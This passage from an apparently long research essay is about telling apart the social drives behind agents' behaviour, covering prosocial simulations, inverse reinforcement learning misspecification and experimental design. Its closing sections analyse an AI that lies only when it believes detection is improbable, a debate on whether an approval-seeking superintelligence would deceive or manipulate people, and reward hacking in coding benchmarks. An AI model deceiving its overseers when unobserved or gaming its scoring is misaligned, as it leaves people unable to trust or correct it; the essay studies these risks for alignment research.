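where r_s is the agent's own coins, r_o is the other player's, w_o measures altruism and w_i measures dislike of inequality. Selfish agents had both weights at zero. Prosocial agents had random values between 0 and 0.5 for each.

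The agents played a five-turn trust game. On each turn, the investor gets ten coins, and the trustee receives three times what the investor sends. In addition, 198 people played 30 games each against computer opponents. Afterwards, 115 of them said they had tried to do well for both players, and 83 said they had played only for themselves.

The prosocial people sent a larger share of their coins than the selfish people, by 15 percentage points. Prosocial agents were also more generous than selfish agents, by eight points with one learning method and three with another. But across the full range of choices, the prosocial agents matched the prosocial people no better than the selfish agents did. The researchers hadn't tuned the weights to fit people's choices, so better-chosen weights might produce a closer match.

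Since the two terms were always switched on together, the results can't show which of them mattered. The game could have separated their effects. The table gives the investor's reward for sending different numbers of coins in a single turn when the trustee never returns anything and each active weight is 0.5.

| Investor's drive | Sends 0 | Sends 2 | Sends 3 | Sends 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 10 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
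| With altruism | 10 | 11 | 11.5 | 15 |
| With dislike of inequality | 5 | 7 | 6 | −15 |
| With both | 5 | 10 | 10.5 | 0 |

The altruistic investor sends all its coins, because the trustee receives three for each one sent. The inequality-averse investor sends only two, since a third would put the trustee ahead. An investor with both drives sends three. This fits the results of Duggins and colleagues, whose prosocial agents kept making small, steady investments against greedy opponents.

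Prosocial people instead occasionally sent the maximum, then went back to sending nothing when the opponent didn't reciprocate. Neither term in the reward predicts this. A person who wants to start a cooperative relationship might well behave this way, so a wish for reciprocity should be a candidate drive too.

### Feeling a partner's hunger

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), an agent earns reward when its energy moves closer to a healthy level. In the simplest environment, modelled on experiments in which capuchin monkeys share food through a mesh, one agent has food and the other has none. At each step the first agent either eats or passes food to its partner. A well-fed agent that doesn't eat has a 10% chance of becoming hungry, and the episode ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps.

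The experiment compared four versions of the agent that had the food. One had only its own needs. Another could also observe whether its partner was hungry. A third couldn't observe this, but half of its partner's need was added to its own. The fourth had both the information and the added need.

The first two hardly ever shared food. The third passed it constantly because it couldn't detect when its partner needed any, and the fourth passed it mostly when its partner was hungry. The same pattern held in a corridor where the agent had to carry the food across, and in an open field where both agents could move and sometimes became too weak to feed themselves.

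The environments separate concern for a partner's need from self-interest and from mere knowledge of the need. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites the result to support the view that care emerges when an agent's self-regulation extends to others. But the uncoupled agents had no other reason to share. In the first two environments, their partner couldn't thank them or return the favour, so a reward for approval could not have produced the same behaviour.

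The agent also had no way to avoid seeing its partner's need. In a later experiment, it had to infer its partner's hunger from an outward expression, which it learned to do by observing how its own expressions corresponded to its own energy. Its reward now depended on how hungry its partner seemed, which is closer to Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. If the agent could turn its back, and an unseen partner counted as well fed, it could keep its partner's hunger from affecting its reward without giving up any food. Adding that action would therefore distinguish this reward from one based on the partner's actual energy, although both lead to sharing in the original environment.

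In the corridor, pairs lasted about 2,100 steps when the agent had learned to read expressions and was coupled to what it read, compared with about 350 when it could only observe. They still lasted about 1,600 steps when the coupled agent interpreted expressions with an untrained, random network, although results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man can't yet explain this result, but it shows that an agent may feed its partner reliably even when its reward tracks the partner's hunger poorly.

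Some differences between reward hypotheses cannot be detected by any such test. These agents' reward was the fall in need from one step to the next, with a discount factor of 0.99. Within an episode, this reward differs from a per-step penalty of 1% of the remaining need only by potential-based shaping, which does not change the optimal policy. Fully trained agents would therefore behave the same whether we describe them as enjoying a partner's recovery or as disliking its hunger.

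### When the caregiver leaves

An agent with no built-in concern for others can also learn to help them if a caregiver rewards it for doing so. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, asked what happens when the caregiver leaves. In their simulation, a boulder blocks another agent's path to a green square. The learner can move the boulder, and the caregiver rewards the learner whenever the other agent reaches the square.

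After 2,400 episodes the caregiver disappeared. An ordinary learner soon stopped helping, because moving carried a small penalty that no reward now offset. A second learner had used the caregiver's rewards to train an internal model of those rewards. When the caregiver left, the model supplied the missing rewards, and this learner kept helping, even in rooms it had never seen.

Removing the caregiver in a simulation is like removing the audience, and it clearly distinguishes the two learners. It wouldn't distinguish the second learner from one with an inborn reward for the other agent's success, because both would keep helping. The internal model works much like imagined approval, which an anonymous gift can't rule out either.

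Another of their experiments suggests a way to tell these apart. In a simpler task, where the learner itself had to reach the square, they trained the internal model on a twelfth of the usual data. After the caregiver left, the learner's internal reward kept rising even as it reached the square less often, because it had found a loop that the faulty model rewarded. An internalised value depends on the experience it was learned from, so it should fail first in situations unlike any the caregiver rewarded. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that a caregiver who praised the moving of boulders might teach a simple learner that moving boulders is the goal. We could test for this by adding a boulder that is in nobody's way.

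The difference between the two learners appeared only because they kept learning after the caregiver left. If they had stopped learning at that moment, both would have kept helping out of habit.

### Can curiosity look like attachment?

Freezing has the opposite effect in simulations of animals that stay close to familiar companions. Young zebrafish prefer fish with the pigment pattern they grew up around, whatever their own pattern. An obvious explanation is an inborn drive to be near one's own group. In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) tested whether a much more general drive could also produce this preference.

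Four orange and four blue artificial fish were raised in separate virtual cups, modelled on the containers in the zebrafish experiment. Each fish saw through a camera on its head and started with random connections in its neural network. Its only reward was for curiosity, which it received when it saw things it had failed to predict. The reward had no term for other fish.

After a million steps, the researchers stopped all learning and gave each artificial fish the same test as the real fish, a choice between a familiar-looking shoal and an unfamiliar one. The artificial fish spent 86% of their time on average with the shoal of the familiar colour. Five spent more than 90%, and the other three between 55% and 63%, although all eight had the same reward and were reared in the same way.

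The researchers argue that a taste for the unpredictable produces a taste for the familiar because companions are the least predictable things in a bare tank, so a curious fish learns to follow them. The fish keeps this habit when learning stops. If learning continued, the fish would probably keep looking for new surprises and not develop a preference for the familiar. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021) described an earlier simulation in which curiosity alone also produced groups when learning stopped after an early period.

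*Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* (McGraw, Lee and Wood, 2024) extended the work to four kinds of curiosity reward, and all four produced shoaling and a preference for familiar companions. The artificial fish moved closer together as they developed, as real zebrafish do over their first 24 days. Fish raised alone showed little or no preference for familiar companions, and fish with a thousandth of the usual curiosity showed a weaker preference.

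These results make the zebrafish's preference weak evidence for an inborn social drive. If a fish with such a drive and a fish with only curiosity would both choose the familiar shoal, a real fish's choice of that shoal hardly favors either explanation. The isolation control doesn't help much either, since a fish with an instinct to bond would also need companions to bond with.

The artificial fish don't match real zebrafish perfectly. Real zebrafish spent only about 62% of their time with the familiar group, while most of the artificial ones spent nearly all of it there. Real fish were also as likely to turn towards one neighbour as towards three, whereas the artificial fish preferred three. McGraw and colleagues suspect that hunger and other needs weaken the preference in real fish. They also stress that they have shown only that curiosity is sufficient for this behaviour, not that it is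 necessary.

We could separate the two explanations by raising fish with calm, predictable companions and an object that moves unpredictably. Curiosity should draw the fish to the object, while a social drive should draw them to the companions.

### Newborn chicks are harder to imitate

An experiment with chicks comes closer to this. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, used records of chicks that hatched in darkness and spent their first week alone with one object on a screen, which rocked back and forth every six seconds. Newly hatched chicks imprint on, or become attached to, whatever they see first. The researchers raised 312 artificial agents in a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber, with three kinds of curiosity reward.

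| | Chicks | Curious agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time beside the familiar object rather than a blank screen | 88% | 59% |
| Share that imprinted | 100% | 37% |
| Share that recognised the object from new angles | 87% | 5% |

The results differed widely between rewards, which the average across agents does not show. Agents with one kind of curiosity spent 67% of their time by the object, while agents with another kind spent 50%, the level expected by chance.

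Agents driven by curiosity may do worse in the chick chamber than in the fish tank because an object that repeats the same movement soon stops being surprising. If so, the chamber is the better place to test curiosity against an inborn tendency to attach, and the chicks' behaviour supports the inborn tendency. But the agents also had a much simpler visual system than a chick, and a weakness in how they learned could produce the same gap.

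Other work on chicks gives independent reasons to expect inborn preferences. According to *Steps towards a computational ethology*, chicks instinctively prefer face-like images and objects that move like living animals, and these preferences influence what they imprint on. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* describes a 2026 model in which newborn animals combine many weak, short-lived biases of this kind to make good choices, such as finding their mother. If this model is right, the hypotheses of a single strong social drive and of pure curiosity are both wrong. Wood (2026), who worked on the chick simulations, now puts more weight on the body, arguing that general-purpose learning develops these abilities when joined to a body with the right structure.

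Chicks raised beside a cagemate behind clear glass later prefer that cagemate to a stranger, but chicks raised behind one-way glass, where the cagemate can't see them, show no such preference. Both groups watch a moving, unpredictable companion, so it seems that a simple curiosity reward would produce a preference in both. Raising agents with this reward behind the same two kinds of glass would be a particularly good test of whether it does.

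### Sixty candidate instincts

Very few of these simulations used an environment chosen to separate rival rewards. Removing the caregiver did separate two kinds of learner. Mao and colleagues designed their desert to expose motives, but varied only the strength of one motive. The fish and chick researchers copied existing animal experiments, which makes the comparison with animals fair, but nobody designed those experiments to test curiosity against attachment. The cost, trust-game and food-sharing studies don't report calculating, before training, which environment would distinguish their reward from a rival.

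The most ambitious plan for comparing drives came from aintelope, a volunteer project that three people from Hamburg's effective altruism community began in 2022. They were responding to Byrnes's call for research into how human social instincts work. They collected more than 60 candidate instincts from neuroscience and other fields, and built a toy world with a simple learning agent. They hoped to show that a few instincts could produce complex behaviour, speed up learning and, in groups of agents, lead to something like altruism or honesty. They kept the code private because they worried about how others might use it.

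By early 2024 the team had grown, registered a non-profit company and obtained funding from the Foresight Institute for two researchers. It had built a simulated savanna, agents that each had several instincts, and maps of where those agents found reward. In its public updates up to that point, the team mentioned experiments on fast learning and alignment but didn't give results or say which instincts it had compared.

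A list of 60 instincts contains 1,770 pairs to tell apart, and most environments will separate only some of them, so the choice of environment matters a lot. If exactly one instinct were at work, six perfectly reliable yes-or-no tests could in principle identify it. But an animal probably has many instincts at once, and if each of the 60 may be present or absent, there are more than 10¹⁸ possible combinations.

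## When does a difference in behaviour fail to reveal a difference in reward?

Two agents with the same reward can behave differently because behaviour also depends on the learning algorithm, what the agent already knew, its training history and chance. It's also possible for agents with different rewards to behave alike. Anyone who tests rival reward hypotheses has to hold these other influences constant or model them correctly.

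### How one drive can produce different behaviour

Two agents can behave differently by chance, because the random seed determines each agent's starting connections and the random events in its training. The eight curious fish described earlier, for example, behaved quite differently from one another despite having the same reward and upbringing. Suppose the helping rates of agents trained on the same reward have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If we train one agent on sympathy and one on approval, and the choice of reward makes no difference, their rates will still differ by 20 points or more about a third of the time. Watching them for longer would measure those two agents more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether the reward caused the difference. With ten agents per reward, the averages would differ by that much by chance only about three times in a thousand.

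Exploration matters because an agent can't learn the value of something it has never tried. Suppose a friend is trapped behind a door that opens after three correct moves in a row, with four moves to choose from each time. An agent moving at random has a 1 in 64 chance on each attempt, so after 20 attempts 73% of such agents will never have seen the friend go free, and a sympathetic agent among them will look indifferent.

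Differences in discounting can look like differences in sympathy. Suppose helping a friend gives an agent a reward of -1 now, and the friend's recovery five steps later gives it a reward of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, the recovery is worth 1.18 when the agent decides, so the agent helps. With a discount factor of 0.8, the recovery is worth only 0.66, so the agent doesn't help, even though its reward for the recovery is the same.

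Two approval-driven agents can also behave differently because of what they remember. If a witness steps behind a screen before the friend gets hurt, an agent that remembers the witness will help, while one that responds only to what it can see will not.

False beliefs can also make agents with different rewards behave alike. An approval-driven agent that wrongly believes a camera is running will help in an empty room, as a sympathetic agent would. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behaviour can leave an agent's model of its world ambiguous, as it can its reward. The false belief may also last. In the model in *Epistemic Traps* (2026), an agent's actions determine the data it learns from, and what it learns determines its next actions. An agent that always helps in the empty room never learns that nobody is watching.

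Training can also leave an agent with a stand-in goal, as it did with the mouse that ran to the corner. An approval-driven agent that always had an audience in training may therefore help in a private test too.

Experience may change the reward itself. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, simulated creatures that inherit the weights in their reward function, update them through experience, and pass on the updated weights. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful in the long run. If human drives change in a similar way, no fixed reward function will explain a person's behaviour over a lifetime.

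### Why language models make poor subjects

An agent built on a language model can understand a story about a friend in trouble without first learning to move around a simulated world. But it has already learned from large amounts of human writing, in which people help each other, explain why and criticise those who don't. It may therefore help before an experimenter rewards it for helping. The people who wrote the text had the drives the experiment is meant to compare, so the agent starts with habits that reflect a mixture of them.

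Suppose a model already helps 95% of the time, and training with a sympathy reward raises this to 97%. Telling those rates apart would take about 600 independent trials. Even then, the result wouldn't show what a sympathy reward teaches an agent that starts without human values. Testing the same model without the added reward measures its existing tendency to help but doesn't remove it. The model may also recognise an anonymous gift as a standard psychology experiment and copy the participants in published studies.

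Small agents that start with random connections are less capable, but the experimenter controls everything they learn.

### When the assumed link from reward to behaviour is wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the observer's behavioural model, which is the assumed rule for how rewards turn into behaviour, and the way the agent really works. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the true rule g and the assumed rule f. If the agent's reward is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward R_h that would explain it:

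$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

When f and g differ, R_h can be wrong even with unlimited data. The inferred reward is still well defined, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, but it may differ from the agent's actual reward.

In the two-room example, suppose we watch a Company agent whose discount is 0.5, but we assume it is 0.9. We then expect a Company agent to choose the friend's room 71% of the time and an Arrival agent 62% of the time, and we see 62%. After 1,000 choices, the odds will typically favour Arrival by tens of millions to 1. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* explains that estimates usually settle as data accumulate even when the model is wrong, so a stable estimate can still be incorrect.

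Every behavioural model of people will be somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, although much research suggests otherwise. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that a wrong assumption about which options a person had can be catastrophic. An experimenter who offers an exit should therefore check that the participant noticed it.

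Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct model of behaviour may not give a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank all possible policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. For the standard behavioural models, even a slight error in the assumed discount makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

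We can see why by adapting one of their examples. A woman can go straight home, for a reward of 0, or visit a sick friend on the way. The table gives two possible rewards for the visit.

| | Reaching the friend | Leaving for home | Value of visiting, discount 0.90 | Value of visiting, discount 0.89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second reward | 89.5 | −100 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

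If she goes straight home, an observer who assumes a discount of 0.90 will find that both rewards fit equally well. But if her discount is really 0.89, she would have gone to her friend under the second reward. The observer may therefore wrongly attribute the second reward to her.

An error about the consequences of actions is just as serious. In another of their examples, the ground is slippery, so an agent that tries to step right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Trying to step right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, so on slippery ground the agent does it under either. On dry ground it would step right under the first reward and avoid it under the second.

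Small errors in measuring behaviour can matter too. An agent that very slightly prefers helping might help 50.1% of the time, and one that very slightly prefers not helping might help 49.9% of the time, although their rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that if behaviour changes continuously with reward, measuring behaviour with anything less than perfect precision can't guarantee a roughly correct reward. Excluding very small rewards doesn't solve this, because a reward can be large and still consist almost entirely of shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

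A wrong value of β, the agent's reliability, only rescales the inferred reward, so it doesn't change the ranking. It can still mislead an experimenter who is comparing drives of fixed strength, as in the example of the emergency before a crowd.

These theorems describe worst cases. The woman's second reward caused trouble only because it contained two huge amounts that almost cancelled. With a discount error of 0.01, those amounts must be at least 100 times as large as the 0.5 at stake. An experimenter comparing a few simple drives can rule out such rewards, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidates might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward remains among them. But a large error in the discount still led to the wrong drive in the two-room example, which had no extreme rewards. Skalse and Abate also cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues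 in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors.

In more recent work, Villin and colleagues consider a demonstrator whose behaviour in every environment fits reward weights slightly different from the true ones. The resulting loss grows only with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to a quarter. This result may not apply when the assumed discount is wrong, because weights that compensate for the error in one environment may not do so in another.

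*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who watches an agent still learning which of several options is best. In a test with four options and 2,000 rounds, the observer made a wrong assumption about how uncertain the agent was at the start. The resulting errors were largest early on and generally shrank as the agent gained experience. When the agent's prior knowledge is in doubt, an experimenter may therefore do better to rely on later choices.

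Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to infer both the reward and the behavioural model correctly from the same data. For example, a woman who likes helping and always chooses what she likes best behaves exactly like one who hates helping and always chooses what she likes least. Rejecting the second explanation requires some outside knowledge of how people make decisions.

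### Why an optimised environment may mislead

Optimal design uses the model first to choose the experiment and then to interpret the result. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) explain in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that a wrong model can therefore harm both steps.

Suppose an experimenter assumes that a response changes in a straight line with some setting x, from −1 to 1, but the response is actually x². The two ends are the most informative places to measure a straight line, so the experimenter measures only there. The response is 1 at both ends, and the experimenter fits a flat line at 1, which is badly wrong in the middle. The average squared error over the whole range is six times as large as it would be with evenly spread measurements. More measurements at the ends would make the experimenter more confident in the wrong line.

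Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, tested adaptively chosen questions on simulated choices between gambles. In each of 1,000 experiments, a program asked 100 questions about whether a simulated person would accept a gamble, drawn from a set of 200. The program assumed that people maximise expected utility. When this was true, choosing questions adaptively worked faster than choosing them at random. When the simulated people instead followed a version of prospect theory, adaptive questions led to worse predictions across the whole set than random ones.

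Sloman and colleagues measured prediction errors, so their result doesn't show how often an optimised test would pick the wrong drive. But optimised tests carry the same risk, because a search for environments that separate the drives favours unusual ones. People may misunderstand an unusual environment or suspect a trick, and nobody will have checked the behavioural model in it. In the three-option task described earlier, switching to the optimised payouts also changed which model best fitted the participants.

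One remedy is to assume that behaviour is noisier than it seems, but the same data then support weaker conclusions. In Sloman and colleagues' straight-line simulations, increasing the assumed standard deviation tenfold removed the disadvantage of adaptive design.

Another remedy is to include some ordinary situations, but this isn't always enough. Tang and colleagues developed a method that favours settings that are informative, representative of those the experimenter cares about, and likely to offset the model's errors. When the model was wrong, the method predicted best in all three of their test problems, but in two of them it chose less representative settings than any other method did.

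Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, give less weight to observations that look like errors. In their example, a program has to locate two signal sources. When some readings were corrupted, standard design failed, but their method found both sources. This approach would help if a few participants pressed the wrong button, but it could do harm if nobody had thought of the participants' real drive, because it could discount the surprising choices that are the best evidence of that drive.

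### When every candidate is false

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses being compared, so one can be strongly favoured even if all are false. Suppose the only candidates are a welfare drive, which predicts that a person will help 90% of the time in private, and an approval drive, which predicts 10%. A person with some other motive helps in 12 of 20 private trials. This result favours welfare by 6,561 to 1. But someone who helped 90% of the time would help 12 times or fewer in only about one in 2,400 such experiments.

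*Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives a more extreme example. One hypothesis is that the success rate has a specific value, and its rival is that the rate is lower, with every lower value equally likely. If all n attempts succeed, the Bayes factor favours the first hypothesis by n + 1 to 1, whatever that value is. If the first hypothesis is that a woman helps 10% of the time, and she helps on all 20 occasions, the Bayes factor favours it by 21 to 1, although it is plainly wrong.

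A test that favours a false reward hypothesis may still be informative. *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex* compares models of how nerve cells connect. When the researchers removed the model that had produced their simulated data, the probability concentrated on one or two of the others rather than spreading evenly. Almost all the models that ended up with no probability were among those least like the missing one. An experimenter may therefore be right to reject a reward hypothesis even when the true one isn't among the candidates, though this depends on the behavioural model being roughly correct.

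### A procedure for checking the answer

The first step is to pair each candidate reward with several learning algorithms and train several agents, each with a different seed, on every pair. Three rewards, three algorithms and ten seeds require 90 agents. The experimenter can then add up the probability of each reward across the algorithms. *Bayesian comparison of explicit and implicit causal inference strategies* used this approach to study how people combine what they see with their sense of motion, because the strategy a person seems to use can depend on what the researcher assumes about noise and prior beliefs. The models' predictions still differed systematically from people's answers in one task. Averaging over several learning algorithms doesn't help if none of them captures how people learn.

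Next, the experimenter adds a "none of these" option, which in a simple version treats every rate of helping as equally likely. In the example above, 12 helpful acts out of 20 favour this option over the welfare drive by 134 to 1, while 18 out of 20 favour the welfare drive by 6 to 1. The option can show that a listed drive fits the data badly, but it can't reveal an unlisted drive, such as a wish for imagined approval, that makes the same prediction as a listed one.

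The third step is a recovery test. The experimenter simulates participants with each candidate reward, analyses their behaviour as if the reward were unknown, and counts how often the analysis recovers the right one. *Estimation-uncertainty affects decisions with and without learning opportunities* describes such a test with 200 virtual participants for each model. The confusion matrix below shows invented results for the three drives in the earlier worked example: welfare, approval and relief from one's own distress.

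| True drive (200 agents each) | Named welfare | Named approval | Named distress relief | Named none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 174 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Approval | 58 | 126 | 4 | 12 |
| Distress relief | 6 | 10 | 170 | 14 |

The analysis correctly identifies 87% of the welfare-driven agents. But of the agents it classifies as welfare-driven, only 73% actually are, because it misclassifies many approval-driven agents. If approval-driven agents were three times as common as each of the other kinds, that figure would fall to 49%. An experimenter who saw this table would look for a better environment before recruiting participants.

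The test should use the conditions and number of trials planned for the real experiment. *Toward 'Computational-Rationality' Approaches to Arbitrating Models of Cognition* simulated its models in the three conditions chosen for the experiment, with the same 150 trials in each. The test's difficulty also depends on the parameter values. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* used values estimated from its participants and recovered nearly all of 12 models. *Time-resolved dynamic computational modeling of human EEG recordings* made the test harder to pass by choosing values at which the rival models made very similar predictions.

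A recovery test can't show that the simulated agents resemble people. If the simulation and the analysis both assume the wrong discount, the test may give perfect results while the real experiment identifies the wrong drive. A harder version of the test simulates agents with one discount or learning algorithm and analyses them as if they had another. This shows which wrong assumptions would change the answer, but only among the assumptions the experimenter tries.

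The experimenter should write down the analysis plan before collecting data, including the candidate reward hypotheses, the learning algorithms, the rules for excluding participants and the odds required to draw a conclusion. *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers* found at least three equally justifiable ways to model response times that include outliers. If each of three analyses gives a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, an experimenter who chooses among them after seeing the results could report a false finding about 14% of the time. A written plan prevents this, but the planned analysis may still be wrong.

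Finally, the experimenter uses the selected reward to predict behaviour in environments that were not used to select it. These should include some ordinary situations, since the environments that separated the drives were probably unusual. *The FDA's adoption of Bayesian methodology* recommends similar checks for drug trials, including validation with independent data when a model relies on strong assumptions.

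A good overall score can hide failures on the choices that matter most. In their simulations, Park and Collins divided the held-out comparisons into four groups by how much the user's true reward differed between the two outcomes, and balanced the groups so easy comparisons didn't dominate the score. With real people the true difference is unknown, but an experimenter can group choices by how strongly the rival drives favour different outcomes.

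Failed predictions alone don't show whether the reward or the behavioural model is wrong. Even if the predictions succeed, a rival reward hypothesis could make the same ones in all of the test environments.

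## What if the rivals disagree only at a scale or level of ability that cannot be simulated?

Some rival hypotheses make different predictions only about environments that nobody can build, or about agents more capable than any that exist. No test can then tell them apart, and Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose an experimenter runs several tests, where test i puts an agent of ability cᵢ in environment θᵢ and gives the result yᵢ. With D standing for all the results, the odds between two hypotheses become

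$$\frac{P(H_1|D)}{P(H_2|D)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\prod_i\frac{P(y_i|H_1,\theta_i,c_i)}{P(y_i|H_2,\theta_i,c_i)}$$

Each fraction in the product is a likelihood ratio. If each result is equally likely under all the hypotheses, in every environment and at every level of ability the experimenter can run, then every ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Every available test has zero expected information gain, so a better search method won't find one that discriminates between the hypotheses.

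Potential-based shaping also leaves the odds between hypotheses unchanged, but this is harmless because shaping never changes the best behaviour in any environment. Hypotheses that disagree only at a scale or level of ability that cannot be simulated do predict different behaviour there, and the difference may be very important.

### An agent that fears only detection

Suppose an AI can gain 1 unit of reward by telling a lie. On one hypothesis, it loses 100 units only if the lie is detected. On the other, it loses 5 units for any lie, detected or not. Both versions always choose the option with the higher expected reward. If p is the AI's estimate of the chance of detection, the first version lies only when 100p is less than 1.

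| Believed chance of detection | Expected penalty | AI that fears only detection | AI that dislikes lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | Honest | Honest |
| 5% | 5 | Honest | Honest |
| 2% | 2 | Honest | Honest |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | Lies | Honest |

The two hypotheses predict different behavior only when an agent believes the risk is below 1%. If the agents in a simulation never believe the risk is under 5%, a million runs at these stakes will not distinguish the hypotheses.

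Honest behaviour in the simulation still rules out an AI that lies whatever the risk. If the AI is equally likely at the start to be that kind, a kind that lies only when it feels safe, or a kind that is always honest, the chance that it would lie when it felt safe falls from two in three before the test to one in two after it. More tests of the same kind can't lower that chance further.

The test depends on the risk of detection the agent believes it faces. Experimenters can record every word, making the real risk 100%, and still learn something if the agent thinks nobody is listening.

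Sometimes the experimenter can change the stakes instead. If a lie gains 10, the AI that fears detection will lie whenever the risk is below 10%, and the simulation can reach risks that low. An AI that dislikes lying itself, say by 20, will stay honest. This test works if the agent weighs the penalty by its probability, but not if any risk it can imagine deters it completely and a risk it can't imagine doesn't deter it at all. Byrnes describes his own honesty in roughly these terms.

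### Would good behaviour survive a great imbalance of power?

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist debating what would happen if a superintelligence, an AI more capable than people at almost everything, had something like Approval Reward.

The pessimist thinks the desire for approval makes people behave well only because they might get caught. Byrnes considers himself more scrupulous about honesty than most people, and when he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone catching him and feels ashamed. He pictures this because it is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies whose discovery would be as inconceivable to it as a "static spinning spherical octagon", and then nothing would stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that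 they could adore it even more. On this view, Approval Reward produces some cooperation among people of similar power because they can catch and shame one another, but it would not make a superintelligence kind to people.

The optimist replies that approval also gives people a sense of pride, which need not aim at any result. For example, some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, but they don't try to brainwash the character into liking them.

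The pessimist answers that pride may work for a while, but in the long run it needs real experiences of winning approval and getting caught. The pessimist adds that people start to think and behave badly in isolation, and also when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, because he had a great deal of power as the leader of Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. And if human kindness does need such experiences, researchers could look for the mechanism and perhaps adjust it in an AI.

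The pessimist suspects that no adjustment would work. An AI that keeps learning from approval will eventually reach situations, such as those created by new technology, where approval no longer matches what its designers wanted. If it stops learning from approval, its old values will lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

The optimist's last argument re-examines Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet if he is confident he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing in public with someone who will think less of him for it. So he seems to be protecting his pride in being honest and correct. The optimist agrees that an AI that merely feared getting caught would be very dangerous, because it would wait until it had a really good plan.

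Byrnes concludes that some motives would survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way. He has more hope for pride that grows out of something the agent already enjoys, such as clearing up its own confusion, than for pride copied from people it admires. An agent that copies others may learn to appear honest, which he thinks is easier to learn than being honest.

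An experimenter could test part of this argument now by offering an agent a small gain for a lie that nobody would mind and, in a separate situation, giving it an unwelcome truth to tell. An agent that wants people to be pleased with it should tell the lie and withhold the truth, while an agent that takes pride in honesty should do the reverse. But this wouldn't show whether the pride would last for years without any real approval or shame, which is the point in dispute. Better neuroscience wouldn't settle it directly either, since the pessimist and the optimist agree on what the reward is and disagree about what it would teach a very powerful agent.

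*My AGI safety research*, Byrnes's 2025 review of his work, describes a broader version of this problem, which is probably his biggest concern about giving an AI social instincts. Human social instincts may have good effects only while the agent that has them runs at human speed, in a human society, with some balance of power. He is not sure that anyone could arrange these conditions for an AI. Elsewhere he imagines AIs that think 100 times faster than people. To such an AI, a human friend's ten-second reply would seem to take about 17 minutes, so approval would reach it very slowly.

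Byrnes's plan for 2026 included working out which parts of a solution can be tested in advance, and how. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he still lists test protocols among the things his approach lacks.

### Other places where a disagreement can hide

Some differences appear only over a long time. An AI that combines sympathy with respect for norms might never break a norm and still gradually shift the norms towards whatever produces the most pleasure. Byrnes's pessimist fears that this could happen unintentionally, as human culture drifts. The optimist expects that an AI in sole charge of the world would notice and object to the pattern. A simulation of a few weeks would look the same either way.

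Length matters even in ordinary programming. *SpecBench* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The largest gap on its measure of hacking was 21 percentage points among tasks of under 10,000 lines of code and 100 points among tasks of over 25,000 lines. Task length explains only about a fifth of the variation, but testing only short tasks would have missed the worst cases.

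Culture can change what a drive applies to. Byrnes gives the example of people who treat bees as automatons until their friends start to care about bees. He also speculates that adults in the ancient Near East, who fed and dressed their statues, saw realistic images as alive until a gradual cultural change between about 1300 and 800 BC. If he is right, the same inborn drives had different effects a few centuries apart. Two versions of a sympathy drive might therefore produce the same behavior toward everyone in a simulated village but different behavior toward beings that no villager has met.

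Rare behaviour is more likely to appear in a larger population. If one agent in a million would abuse its position, a test of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of including one, but a million agents in use have a 63% chance. Large societies can also develop norms and institutions that a few dozen simulated agents never would.

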